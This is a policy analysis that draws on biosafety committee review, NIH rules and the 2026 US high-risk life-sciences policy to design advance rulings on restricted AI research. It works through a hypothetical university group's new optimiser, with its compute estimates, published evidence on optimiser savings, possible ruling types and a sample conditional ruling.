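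| III-B | Approval from NIH's Office of Science Policy and the committee before starting | Making DNA that carries the genes for an extremely potent toxin |
| III-C | Committee approval before starting | Putting engineered genetic material into a human volunteer |
| III-D | Committee approval before starting | Altering a disease-causing virus that can still replicate |
| III-E | Notice to the committee when the work starts | Some work with genetically modified plants |
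| III-F | Nothing under the Guidelines | DNA that never enters a cell, virus or organism |

Some of these boundaries are easier to apply than others. The toxin tier covers toxins that kill vertebrates at doses below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, according to MTSU (2026), the safety office of Middle Tennessee State University. A researcher can look up a toxin's lethal dose. The top tier requires a prediction, because Tulane University's *Recombinant DNA Categories* limits it to drug resistance that "could compromise" the control of disease. Reasonable people could disagree about that prediction, much as they could about whether a training method would "materially advance" AI toward superintelligence.

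Universities deal with unclear cases by having researchers register anyway. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) advises researchers to register any experiment whose category is unclear, and Kennesaw State wants registration even for exempt work. A local filing takes little effort compared with a request to a federal agency, and it lets somebody else check the scientist's view that the work is exempt. The notice tier is also useful because the committee learns about low-risk work and can intervene, but the researcher doesn't have to wait.

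### One experiment from registration to amendment

Suppose a virologist wants to add the gene for a glowing protein to a human adenovirus, a common cause of colds, and watch the virus spread through human cells in a dish. The virus can still replicate, so the experiment needs committee approval before it starts.

The virologist makes the first risk assessment, proposes a containment level and registers the protocol. NIH sorts disease-causing microbes into four risk groups, according to how badly they harm people and whether treatments exist, and puts human adenoviruses in the second. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which contains a draft replacement for the Guidelines, sets out steps for this assessment that broadly match the current rules. The assessor considers the hazards of the parent organism, then how the genetic change might alter them, and then the risks of handling, such as needles,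 large volumes or procedures that throw droplets into the air. A glowing protein probably won't make an adenovirus more dangerous, so the virologist proposes the second of four biosafety levels, which has restricted access and safety cabinets but not the sealed, specially ventilated rooms of the higher levels.

The committee then makes its own assessment. Zach Adelman, who chaired the committee at Virginia Tech, told Undark that protocols ran 50 to 100 pages. He assigned each one to members who knew the subject, and when nobody at the university did, he sent it to someone at another institution. At meetings, members considered the scientist's experience and training, as well as the laboratory space. When Undark's reporter attended a meeting at New York Medical College, members were debating whether a study of another family of viruses belonged at the first or second containment level.

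If the committee approves the experiment, it tells the virologist which containment level and other conditions apply. Under the draft, approvals would last at most three years, after which the researcher would have to submit a new registration for review.

Eight months later, the virologist wants to replace the glowing protein with one that weakens the immune response to the virus, and to infect mice. Both changes could alter the risk, so the committee has to approve them before the new work begins. Universities differ over the paperwork. The University at Albany's *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC)* accepts a simple modification when the only change is a new project that uses the same procedures, but the committee can require a new application for changes it considers substantial. NIH's draft would let one member or a small group approve minor amendments.

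The amendment procedure is probably the most useful part of biosafety review for AI. A commodity jurisdiction determination covers one fixed product, whereas a biosafety approval covers a research plan and can be amended when the plan changes. AI researchers also revise their plans after seeing early results, and under one-off rulings they might not notice when their project no longer matched the one officials had cleared.

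NIH's draft would require a local committee to petition NIH when an experiment involves a novel or newly emerged agent that has no recommended containment level. The petition would have to describe the agent and its modifications, the planned manipulations, and the committee's own assessment and proposed containment, with supporting data. NIH would then set the level, and the committee could not approve the experiment until NIH answered. This closely resembles a request for an advance ruling, except that the applicant is a committee that has already studied the question.

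### Who sits on a committee

A biosafety committee needs at least five members. Together, they must have expertise in recombinant DNA technology and be able to judge its safety and identify risks, according to NIH's self-assessment form for institutions. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI* states that at least two members must have no other connection to the institution and must represent the surrounding community. Under NIH's draft, an institution with laboratories at the two highest biosafety levels would also need its biological safety officer as a voting member.

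Members may not review their own projects. Under the draft, a member who steps aside could still count toward the quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote, so only a few members of a five-person committee might judge a colleague's work.

The outside members are often scientists or biosafety experts, according to Undark. This makes them weaker representatives of the neighbourhood, but it may make them better reviewers. At a Columbia University meeting, a community member with clinical research experience asked whether a laboratory planning to study two dangerous coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had adequate procedures to keep them from mingling. A neighbour without that background might not have thought to ask. Adelman doubted that the public role works anywhere as NIH intended.

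### How well the committees perform

Government auditors examined the committees in 1987. GAO's *Role of Biosafety Committees* includes a survey of them and a study of an incident at Montana State University, where a plant scientist had injected elm trees with genetically altered bacteria without the necessary federal approval. One problem the auditors discussed in that study was how to define a "deliberate release", so unclear categories were already causing trouble in the system's second decade.

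The best-known criticism came from Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons. In 2004 he asked 390 committees for their minutes, which the Guidelines require them to release. Many refused, and some apparently had no working committee. Hammond recalled that Utah State University, where researchers studied agents that could be used as biological weapons, had no record of its committee ever meeting.

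GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), a reprinted press report, adds that Hammond evaluated 218 college and university committees based on their responses. The committees and NIH replied that many universities had misunderstood the Guidelines, whose broad wording allowed several interpretations. NIH sent two memoranda to clarify what it expected. This explanation is plausible but not very reassuring, because it means that hundreds of local bodies had been applying a broad rule for decades without agreeing on their basic duties.

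Another Sunshine Project survey of 439 committees rated fewer than 5% as giving the public adequate access, according to The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*. The survey mostly measured openness, since a committee that ignores a campaigner's letter may still review experiments carefully.

Hammond's next survey came closer to testing the reviews themselves. Hammond (2007), in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond*, told Congress that the group had asked every registered institution in 2006 for three years of minutes. From the responses, it picked 100 institutions with laboratories at the third biosafety level or higher, and compared their minutes with public databases of federal grants that seemed to need such laboratories. The minutes showed a review of every relevant grant at two institutions, at least half at 11, fewer than half at 28, and none at 27.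 The other 32 had no relevant grants in the databases.

Hammond put the success rate at 2%, but that figure includes the 32 institutions with nothing to match. Among the remaining 68, the minutes accounted for every grant at 3% and for none at 40%. These figures are still poor, but they don't prove that the research went unreviewed, and they are better evidence of bad record-keeping. Only 27% of the 100 institutions routinely named organisms in their minutes, so a committee could have reviewed a project without the minutes making that clear. A third of the committees reviewed only genetic engineering, and the Guidelines did not require them to review work on unmodified pathogens.

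Academic researchers also surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Undark reports that many of those that responded were failing to train their members, and many let a few people approve research without the full committee, which the Guidelines forbid. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions had no formal process for making sure that relevant experiments reached the committee. The true picture could have been worse, because the committees were describing themselves and the worst ones may not have answered. A 2008 talk at Stanford, announced in CISAC's *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, drew on several years of survey data and reported serious, continuing problems.

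A later survey, *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, compares committees' structure, resources and practices across the country and emphasises vast differences in their size and scope. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* reports on a questionnaire sent to 1,096 biosafety professionals in 2024. Researchers received 541 full or partial responses and excluded 21 from outside the United States. They asked about the oversight of research that could be misused or could create pandemic pathogens, including how effective respondents thought it was. Such answers can show what practitioners believe, but not whether their committees reach the right decisions.

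None of these surveys appears to have given the same protocol to several committees and compared their decisions, or to have checked approvals against later accidents. After 50 years, there is still no good estimate of how often biosafety committees get a case wrong.

Defenders of the committees also have some evidence. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant and former federal employee, told Undark that weak programmes were rare in her experience, because institutions have too much to lose from an accident. The three New York meetings that Undark observed included brisk discussion of real risks. NIH has also acted in bad cases. It found that Virginia Tech's committee was not functioning properly and made the members re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Adelman said that scientists there were used to "rubber-stamping", and that he had to tell senior colleagues their work fell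 short while he was seeking tenure. He concluded that a committee can work if it has a committed chair and strong university support.

NIH mostly waits for others to report problems. It once announced site visits in its compliance reminder, but Jessica Tucker, a senior NIH official, told Undark in 2022 that the agency does not audit committees because auditing is not its role as a funder. Critics also object that each institution judges its own research, a conflict of interest that any local AI board would have too.

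Public access to minutes has improved since then. When Undark asked eight New York institutions for their minutes, none supplied them within six weeks. Institutions must now post the minutes of meetings held since 1 June 2025 on a public website, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. A researcher could now repeat Hammond's comparison without having to request minutes.

### Federal review of the most dangerous pathogens

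The riskiest work has always faced checks beyond local approval. In 2014, the government paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen new properties such as the ability to spread more easily. It ended the pause in 2017 with a framework for work expected to create or enhance a pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, reviewed proposals for such work before NIH could fund them.

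Very few projects met that description, and the department appears to have reviewed only three in the framework's first five years. Critics thought the definition was too narrow, since an experiment could worry them a great deal without clearly meeting both conditions. They also pointed out that the funding agency chose which proposals to refer, so the reviewers never saw projects that the agency's staff overlooked. People also objected that the department did not publish the reviewers' names or their detailed reasoning.

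Supporters could answer that only a handful of experiments carry a pandemic risk, so a well-targeted rule should produce few referrals. Officials also had some reason to protect the reviewers' identities, because virologists were receiving threats. But outsiders couldn't see the rejected referrals, so they couldn't tell whether the rule was well targeted or too lax. The same doubt applied to Commerce, which rarely referred classification requests.

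In 2024 the government replaced this framework with a wider one that also covered research others could misuse. At a national workshop that October, biosafety officers and research administrators complained that the policy was too long and unclear. Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for tighter control, objected in *New USG DURC policy* that the department funding the research would still make the national-security judgements, and that the applicant's own institution would conduct the first review.

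The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it.

### The 2025 order and the paused projects

The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and promised a new policy within a few months. NIH sent institutions notices about the order on 7 May and 18 June, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Scientists had to decide which of their projects met the new definition, which was broader than the old one and which no agency had yet explained in detail.

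According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, the US government paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Yet tuberculosis is an unlikely cause of a sudden pandemic, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. The pause also stopped some antibody research that had no direct connection with a pathogen.

People who wanted stricter limits were also unhappy. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky virus research. The suspension may therefore have been both too broad and too narrow, which can easily happen when officials enforce a general definition before anyone is available to interpret it.

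### The July 2026 policy

The replacement came more than 14 months after the order. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, including making a biological agent more harmful, helping it spread, changing which hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct one. Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks or achieves such an outcome, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it, if the research could also have significant negative consequences for society.

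A second category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could produce one of these outcomes with similar consequences. Agencies may fund it only after a new independent review body has checked that it does not belong in the first category. The boundaries of these two categories resemble the outer and inner boundaries of restricted research in MIRI's draft agreement.

To decide whether research has the potential for a listed outcome, researchers must ask whether relevant experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". They may ignore outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy does not define "substantial risk" or attach a number to "non-trivial likelihood", so one expert might consider a 2% chance non-trivial while another considers it highly unlikely.

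The virologist's amended experiment involves a gene that weakens the immune response to an adenovirus, which could well fall under the listed outcome of disrupting a beneficial immune response. It is much harder to say whether the experiment could also have significant consequences for society, since the virus usually causes a cold but the altered version might behave differently. Even if the local committee is satisfied with the second biosafety level, the virologist still has to confirm in writing whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function research, potentially so, or neither.

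If the answer is "potentially", an internal panel of at least five experts helps write a first analysis of risks and benefits before the application goes in. If the agency is interested, the panel and the virologist prepare a full assessment, including a plan for changing the experiment so that it cannot become prohibited research. The review body then has 90 days "to the extent practicable", or 30 for urgent cases, to make a recommendation to the funding agency. A favourable recommendation is not binding. If it later seems that the project may meet the definition of prohibited research, the virologist must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours.

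If the answer is "neither", the project avoids all this, but the review body may audit up to a quarter of such answers each year. If the answer is wrong, the researcher and the institution can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. A cautious university would probably report a lot of harmless work as potentially dangerous. Craswell and Calfee's model predicts this excess caution, which would fill the new body's queue with easy cases.

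ASPR, the government's health-preparedness office, says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the policy turns several complex and subjective policies into a single clear standard. Many scientists disagree. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will make the rules harder to follow. One of them, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, told reporters quoted by 虎嗅网 that the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, said it was meant to chill all research on infectious disease.

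The American Society for Microbiology argued that shutting down such broadly defined categories would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports. The policy exempts developing essential medical products and directs reviewers to weigh benefits for vaccines and treatments against possible harm. Both provisions help, but they also give applicants more to argue about.

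Much of the disagreement comes from a deliberate change of method. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that earlier federal frameworks relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new one is based on the possible consequences of the research. A list is easy to apply but misses dangerous experiments on unlisted organisms. Judging research by its possible consequences can catch those experiments, but it requires scientists to predict their results.

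The policy called for the review body within 90 days, by 18 October 2026, and for agency guidance to institutions within 120 days, by 17 November. In early September, NIH was keeping the suspended projects on hold until it had set its own requirements. NIH apparently had not published them by early December, so some scientists have probably waited a year and a half to learn whether their work is allowed.

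### NIH's plan to replace the Guidelines

NIH is rewriting its ordinary biosafety rules at the same time. It announced the effort in September 2025 (NIH, 2025), and groups such as ABSA International (2026), which represents biosafety professionals, sent in their views before NIH published its draft in August 2026. The comment period closed on 19 October. NIH planned to issue the final policy in the autumn (*Biosafety Modernization Initiative*, 2026) but does not seem to have done so yet. The policy would take effect six months after publication, so the old Guidelines still apply.

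The draft widens the rules from genetic engineering to all biohazards, including unmodified microbes that cause human disease. This would close the gap that made Hammond's comparison hard to interpret. NIH (2026) would also remove most genetically modified plants from the system and let a single committee member approve several kinds of low-risk work, as long as the approval goes into the minutes of the next full meeting. The surveys from 2002 to 2010 had found many committees already letting one member approve work, in breach of the rules.

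The draft also includes a national centre that would collect confidential reports of near misses. NIH could not use these reports to punish an institution unless the incident had caused an infection or a release. An AI authority could benefit from a similar system, since researchers who discover halfway through a project that they may have broken a rule have a strong reason not to report it if doing so would end their funding.

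### Adapting the committees to AI research

Biosafety committees show that reviewers can judge an experiment from a written plan, without knowing the result, at least well enough that institutions have relied on them for half a century. The reviewers compare the plan with something familiar and ask what the change might do. An AI reviewer could likewise start from an existing training method, examine the proposed modification, and consider how much computing power the project would use and who would have access to the resulting model.

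The draft agreement could also adopt the Guidelines' tiers. It currently has nothing like their notice tier. If researchers could start small experiments near the boundary as soon as they had notified a local board, the Research Controls division would have fewer requests to answer. But a board might read a notice too late. A cap on computing power would limit the damage in some cases, though it would do little about an experiment whose danger lies in a new idea.

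Local knowledge would help with some questions more than others. A biosafety committee knows whether a laboratory's ventilation works and whether a scientist trains students properly. An AI board could know who controls the computing cluster, whether the logs are reliable and whether a team has kept to earlier limits. But whether an algorithm would advance general capabilities doesn't depend on the university, and hundreds of boards would probably reach different answers. It would make more sense for a central body to rule on each category of research and for local boards to check that researchers keep to the conditions.

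The list of organisms is the hardest thing to copy. The virologist's assessment began with an adenovirus in the second risk group, a category based on long experience of what the virus does to people. AI researchers have no comparable catalogue of training methods with known hazards, and the danger that MIRI wants to prevent has not happened yet. Under NIH's draft, reviewers of an organism built from several sources should assume at first that every genetic sequence will work as it did in its original host, and should consider the highest risk group among the sources. An AI authority could similarly presume that a technique that improved one model will improve others. That would be a workable starting point, but much ordinary machine-learning research consists of such techniques, so the presumption could send a large share of the field's work to the central body.

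Containment also works differently in biology and AI. For most experiments, a biosafety committee can reduce the risk by requiring a better laboratory, and the scientist can still do the work and publish the result. But a more efficient AI training method becomes available to everyone once its inventor publishes it, however secure the original computers were. An AI board could require secrecy, but the researcher would then lose much of the reason for doing the work at a university.

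## Writing a request and choosing the possible answers

An exporter starts by filing form DS-4076, and a virologist starts by registering the research with a biosafety committee. An AI authority would need its own form, which applicants would have to complete before anyone knew how the research would turn out.

Suppose a university group that builds software for reading medical scans has an idea for a new optimiser, the part of a training program that adjusts a model's numbers after each batch of examples. The group thinks its optimiser could train a model to the same accuracy with 30% less computation. It wants to test the idea on models that find tumours in scans, using eight Nvidia H100 chips for two weeks.

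### A project below both computing limits

The draft agreement rates an H100 at 989 teraFLOP/s, or 989 trillion operations a second, in 16-bit arithmetic. Real training reaches only part of that speed, and 40% is a reasonable guess. Two weeks is 1,209,600 seconds, so the project would use:

8 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 1,209,600 ≈ 3.8 × 10²¹ operations

That is less than half the 10²² operations at which the draft requires approval and monitoring. Eight chips are half the 16 that anyone may keep outside a monitored facility. Neither limit would bring the project to an inspector's attention, so only the research rules could restrict it.

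The margin is smaller than it looks, because an H100 works about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic and the draft counts either the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of full speed would reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days. Eight chips would need 14.6 days, so the group would reach about 9.6 × 10²¹ in its two weeks. A request that gave only the number of chips and days would omit the most important detail here, which is whether the group will use 8-bit arithmetic.

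### What the group would have to file

The draft already requires a report for training runs above 10²² operations that includes all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total computation. A request for a research ruling could begin with the same items, but much of the code would not exist yet. Officials would also need to know what the group hopes to find and what it will do with the result.

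| Part of the request | What the imaging group might write |
|---|---|
| Method | The update rule in mathematical notation, how it differs from AdamW (the standard optimiser), and which variants the group may try |
| Models and data | Image models with 100 million and 300 million parameters, trained on two named collections of scans |
| Computing power | Eight H100s at the university's own cluster for 14 days, in 16-bit arithmetic; about 3.8 × 10²¹ operations, including failed runs |
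| Expected effect | Probably 10% to 30% less computation than a well-tuned AdamW, with a small chance of more than 50% |
| Application | Finding lung tumours, though the method might also work on other kinds of data |
| Stopping points | After the runs at each model size, or earlier if the saving exceeds 50% |
| Publication plan | A paper and open code six months after the last run |
| Earlier rulings | None for this group; one for a similar optimiser, with an explanation of the differences |

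The group has the most reason to be vague about what its method can be used for. The mathematics of a typical optimiser isn't specific to scans, but admitting this makes the work sound more general. The form should therefore ask directly whether the method would work unchanged on a language model, and what evidence the group has either way.

The description of the method has to cover everything the group might try. This is harder if an AI agent runs the experiments, since it could generate and test hundreds of optimisers in two weeks. The group would then have to describe the search by stating what the agent may alter, which tests it may run, and when a person looks at the results. The draft counts a large search over training settings as a training run if it updates a model's parameters, so the estimate should also include the computation for the whole search.

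Earlier rulings matter because a group that was refused could otherwise ask again through a collaborator in another country. The authority should also borrow Commerce's rule that applicants recommend a classification and explain it. The imaging group would recommend "unrestricted" and tell officials which words in the agreement it was relying on.

### The effect that nobody can predict

Export officials can usually measure what a product does, but the imaging group's 30% is only what it hopes to achieve. The history of a real optimiser shows that such a figure can settle very little, even after the research is done.

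Muon came out of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, according to the blogger varunneal, and the developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5, later adopted it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 to the list. In *Muon*, its inventors, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), claim that it improves sample efficiency (how much a model learns from a given amount of data) by more than 30%.

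Other researchers then measured Muon's advantage over AdamW and got very different answers. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10% to 15% less text to reach the same result. *Muon* (2025), a paper with the same main title as the inventors' page, reports that Muon needs about half the computation and finds that this saving grows slightly with model size.

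*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite trend. The team tuned each optimiser carefully and trained language models of four sizes. The fastest optimisers, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. In terms of the imaging group's figure, the saving fell from 29% to 9%. Many earlier claims of doubled speed came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing one setting in a widely copied recipe made AdamW itself twice as fast.

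The answer also depends on whether the researcher counts data or training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the two optimisers on two language models and two image models. Muon won every comparison that gave both the same data. Measured by training time, it won on images but lost on language, because its own calculations took up more than half the time.

An honest applicant could therefore have cited published evidence that an existing method saved anywhere from 9% to about half. So the form should ask for a range, the baseline, the size of the models behind the estimate, and whether the saving is in data, operations or time. The estimate would help officials decide how closely to look at a project, but it is too weak to determine the ruling.

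### Ruling on the plan, the result or in stages

If the authority rules on the plan, it decides whether the group may run this code on these data with these chips. Inspectors can check this afterwards, and a group that keeps to the plan is safe whatever it discovers. One objection is that the optimiser might save 80% instead of 30%, and the group would then have made a major advance with official approval.

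Ruling on the expected result deals with that case and is closer to the wording of the draft, which restricts research according to what it "would" do. But it makes the legality of an experiment depend on luck. In the earlier hypothetical, a project was worth 100 to its researcher and the penalty was 1,000. With those figures, if the imaging group sees a 5% chance that the saving will exceed the permitted level, the project is worth only 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 even after a favourable ruling. The group would also have a reason to measure the saving less carefully, or to choose a baseline that made it look small.

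Under a staged ruling, the board approves the first experiments, requires a report, and decides about later experiments after seeing the results, much as a biosafety committee reviews amendments. This suits research better, but the stages have to end at the right points. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimisers can change late in a run, as the training program makes smaller and smaller adjustments. A report from the middle of a run, or on only one size of model, could therefore be misleading. Stages also add delays, and a two-week project doesn't have time for many.

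The draft has a provision that would reduce the pauses. When inspectors approve a monitored training run, the technical body also approves in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make. A research ruling could likewise approve a range of results in advance. The group would go straight on to the larger model unless the saving exceeded an agreed level, in which case it would wait for an official.

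The best arrangement is probably to rule on the plan and use the results only to decide what the group may do next. The group would never be punished because an approved experiment worked too well, but it might have to stop there and keep the details confidential. For such cases, the draft requires each country to set up a secure way to report and contain "inadvertent discoveries" that turn out to be restricted.

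### Pre-registration for high-risk organisations

The published proposal closest to a filing system for AI research came from MIRI in June 2026. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways for governments to check compliance with a research ban, and leaves open which research the ban should cover. One of the 28 would require high-risk organisations and researchers to register their research plans with the authorities, who would review them. Organisations and researchers are "high-risk" if they are relatively likely to do important prohibited work, either because their lawful work resembles it or because they have the skills and resources to do it.

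The main aim of registration is to prevent accidental violations, since a reviewer could warn researchers before they begin that their plan looks prohibited. Registration might also stop violators from plausibly claiming that they misunderstood the rule. If a registered organisation is later found doing prohibited research, either the authorities misclassified its plan or somebody evaded the registration process, and evasion is itself a flagrant violation.

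Scher also cautions that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict. This weakens the argument about excuses, because a prediction can prove wrong without any misclassification or evasion. The imaging group could describe its plan honestly, the reviewers could classify it sensibly, and the optimiser could still turn out to save 80%. Registration would at least leave a dated record of what the group had expected, which would help distinguish honest researchers from dishonest ones.

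Scher rates several safeguards as stronger than pre-registration, which comes seventh in an informal ranking of 12 measures for declared organisations, well behind automated review of all their code and full-time auditors. Those two measures would show what researchers actually did, not just what they said they would do in a registered plan.

Pre-registration also differs from an advance ruling in that it is compulsory. Scher proposes it as one of many ways to assure other countries that everyone is complying, and doesn't specify whether a favourable review would bind the authorities later. The imaging group might not have to register, since a medical laboratory is an unlikely place for a breakthrough in general AI. That may depend on whether its work on optimisers makes it high-risk, which is close to the question it wants answered. An authority that adopted Scher's system would still need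 to accept voluntary requests from groups that don't have to register, and it could use the same form for registrations and requests.

### How the wording changes the answer

The two published versions of Article VIII would treat the imaging group very differently.

The version on the If Anyone Builds It website restricts improvements to "the methods used to create frontier models" if they would increase capabilities or make AI development, deployment or use more efficient. Its *Article II* defines those methods broadly and names optimisers among them. The article sets no minimum size for the improvement and makes no exception for medical work, so an official could finish the analysis in a few minutes. The new optimiser is meant to make training more efficient, so the project is restricted, even if it saves only 1%.

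Under the article, the Research Controls division would then decide whether the project is controlled or banned. A group whose optimiser failed could also argue afterwards that its research had never been restricted, because the wording covers improvements and a failed optimiser is not an improvement.

Applying the November 2025 report takes more steps. Its training clause covers only methods for "general-purpose AI systems" that would "significantly" raise capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed to develop such systems. The project might also qualify for the exemption for specific applications.

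The report doesn't define "dramatically", but its discussion of past progress provides a basis for comparison. A 30% saving makes the same computation go 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as far. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the field gains that much in about four months. The transformer reduced the computation needed about sevenfold. By comparison, the saving the imaging group hopes for is useful but not dramatic, so the project is probably unrestricted.

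| Version of the project | Book website | November 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser that exploits features found only in scans | Restricted on a literal reading | Unrestricted |
| General optimiser, tested only on scans, 30% saving expected | Restricted | Probably unrestricted |
| The same optimiser, tested on a language model too | Restricted | Doubtful: the exemption no longer helps, but 30% is hardly dramatic |
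| The same tests, with an 80% saving expected | Restricted | Probably restricted |

The report's commentary complicates this reading. Its notes on Article VIII explain that the prohibition would need to cover "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". An official who followed that sentence would reach the same answer as the book. But the drafters also want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, and an applicant would naturally quote that instead. Whoever finishes the text should settle which statement officials are to follow before anybody files a request.

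A serious argument for the broader wording is that small savings add up. Five or six savings of 30%, if they worked together, would save as much as the transformer did, and an authority that judged each one alone might clear them all. The contest that produced Muon shows how small savings can add up. According to varunneal, the record time fell from 45 minutes to about 2.2 as competitors refined the optimiser and tested each other's changes.

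But the book's wording would restrict much of ordinary machine learning, since researchers in almost every application try to make training more efficient. A better way to handle accumulation might be to keep the narrower wording and have the authority track the total efficiency gain from all the methods it has cleared. It could then give all applicants stricter answers as the total approached a published limit. This would be less predictable for applicants than a fixed rule, but they would at least have warning of the change.

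The draft has another protection against accumulation. Training runs above 10²² operations may use only techniques on a whitelist kept by the technical body. Even if the imaging group received a favourable ruling and published its optimiser, nobody could lawfully use it in a run above that threshold until the body had added it to the list. A ruling that the research is unrestricted should state that it doesn't add the optimiser to the whitelist. The whitelist can't prevent use in small or hidden clusters, where a more efficient method would worry the drafters most.

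### Four possible answers

An *unrestricted* ruling would mean that the imaging group's project, as described, falls outside the research rules. The group could start at once, with no monitoring and no duty to report its results.

A *controlled* ruling would mean that the project is restricted but may proceed under monitoring. A small group might have to store logs, admit an inspector and perhaps send its paper for review before publication, another measure in Scher's catalogue.

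A *prohibited* ruling would stop the project, and it should identify which part caused the refusal. If the optimiser is the problem, the group could still train its tumour model with AdamW. The group would also need instructions for handling its existing code and notes, because the draft forbids sharing prohibited research as well as doing it.

A *conditional* ruling would treat the project as unrestricted as long as the group keeps to stated limits. Unlike under a controlled ruling, the group would remain outside the restriction and manage most of the compliance itself. This answer suits the imaging project well because officials would mainly worry that the optimiser might be useful for general-purpose models. Limits on the models, the computation and the release of the code could address that worry without stopping the medical work.

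Under the November 2025 wording, an invented ruling might read:

> The Research Controls division finds that the project described in the group's request is unrestricted while the group observes these limits.
>
> 1. The group will use the optimiser only to train image models with up to 300 million parameters, on the scans listed in the request. It will not use the optimiser on language models or other general-purpose models.
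> 2. The project will use no more than eight H100 chips, at the named cluster, and no more than 5 × 10²¹ operations in total, including failed runs.
> 3. The group will compare the optimiser with a tuned version of AdamW at two model sizes and will report the results for each size when its runs end. If the saving exceeds 50% at either size, the group will start no further runs and will notify the division within three working days.
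> 4. The group may publish its medical results at any time. It will not release the optimiser's code, or a description detailed enough to reproduce it, until the division has replied to its final report.
> 5. This ruling binds the division and the national agency for twelve months. If the research categories change, the group will stop the affected work when notified, but the change will not make earlier work unlawful.

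The computing limit is about 30% above the group's estimate, to allow for the usual crashed runs and repeated tests. The 50% trigger is a judgement, set high enough that the result the group hopes for would not interrupt the project and low enough to catch a saving larger than anyone expects.

### What would void the ruling

False or incomplete facts should void the ruling from the start. Suppose the group had already tried the optimiser on a small language model, seen a 40% saving and left this out of the request. The division would have ruled on a different project from the real one, and the group could not claim the ruling's protection even for runs that stayed within every limit.

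A breach during the project should usually have a narrower effect. If any breach voided the whole ruling, researchers would have a strong reason to hide their mistakes. Suppose a doctoral student used the optimiser on a language model in the second week. That experiment would fall outside the ruling, and the division could withdraw protection from everything done afterwards, but the earlier work on scans would remain lawful. If the group went 2% over its computing limit because a run crashed and restarted, it would make more sense to require a correction than to void anything.

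An unexpectedly good result should not void the ruling as long as the group stops work and reports it. A stranger's misuse of the published optimiser should not void the ruling either, since the group can't control that.

Rule changes are harder to handle. The draft allows the head of the technical body to redraw the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it for longer. Under the fifth limit in the sample, the group would stop work when notified but would not be punished for what it had already done. It could resume if the change lapsed. For a two-week project, stopping and resuming might mean paying for the computing time twice.

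### Whether a cap on computation helps

A computing limit is the easiest condition to write and check, so officials would probably put one in most conditional rulings, though it could still allow many innovations. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the computation used in the original papers' experiments for 36 innovations found in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, the imaging group's hardware. A cap on total operations at the level used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would also have ruled out only about half.

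The published experiments behind AdamW are estimated to have taken about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, and those behind the transformer 4 × 10¹⁹. The group's imaging project would use more than 200 times as many operations as the AdamW experiments and nearly 100 times as many as the transformer experiments.

Barnett points out that these figures leave out failed attempts and early explorations that never reached a paper, so the inventors used more than the figures show. Barnett also notes that researchers who knew their budget was limited would waste less. The study covers only the first stage of training and only models whose developers described their methods, and the largest companies' secret innovations may have needed much more.

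A cap could matter more for future work. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, the median would reach about 10²⁴ operations, and a group limited to 5 × 10²¹ would be unable to test many ideas. But the trend comes from a period when computation was plentiful, and a cap would push researchers toward ideas that need less of it to test.

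The type of cap also matters, so the sample ruling limits both the number of chips and the total operations. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no total computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and a few short tests could show that they worked. Some of those tests still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s, so a limit on chips would have stopped it but a limit on total operations would not. A group can get around a limit on chips alone by running them for longer.

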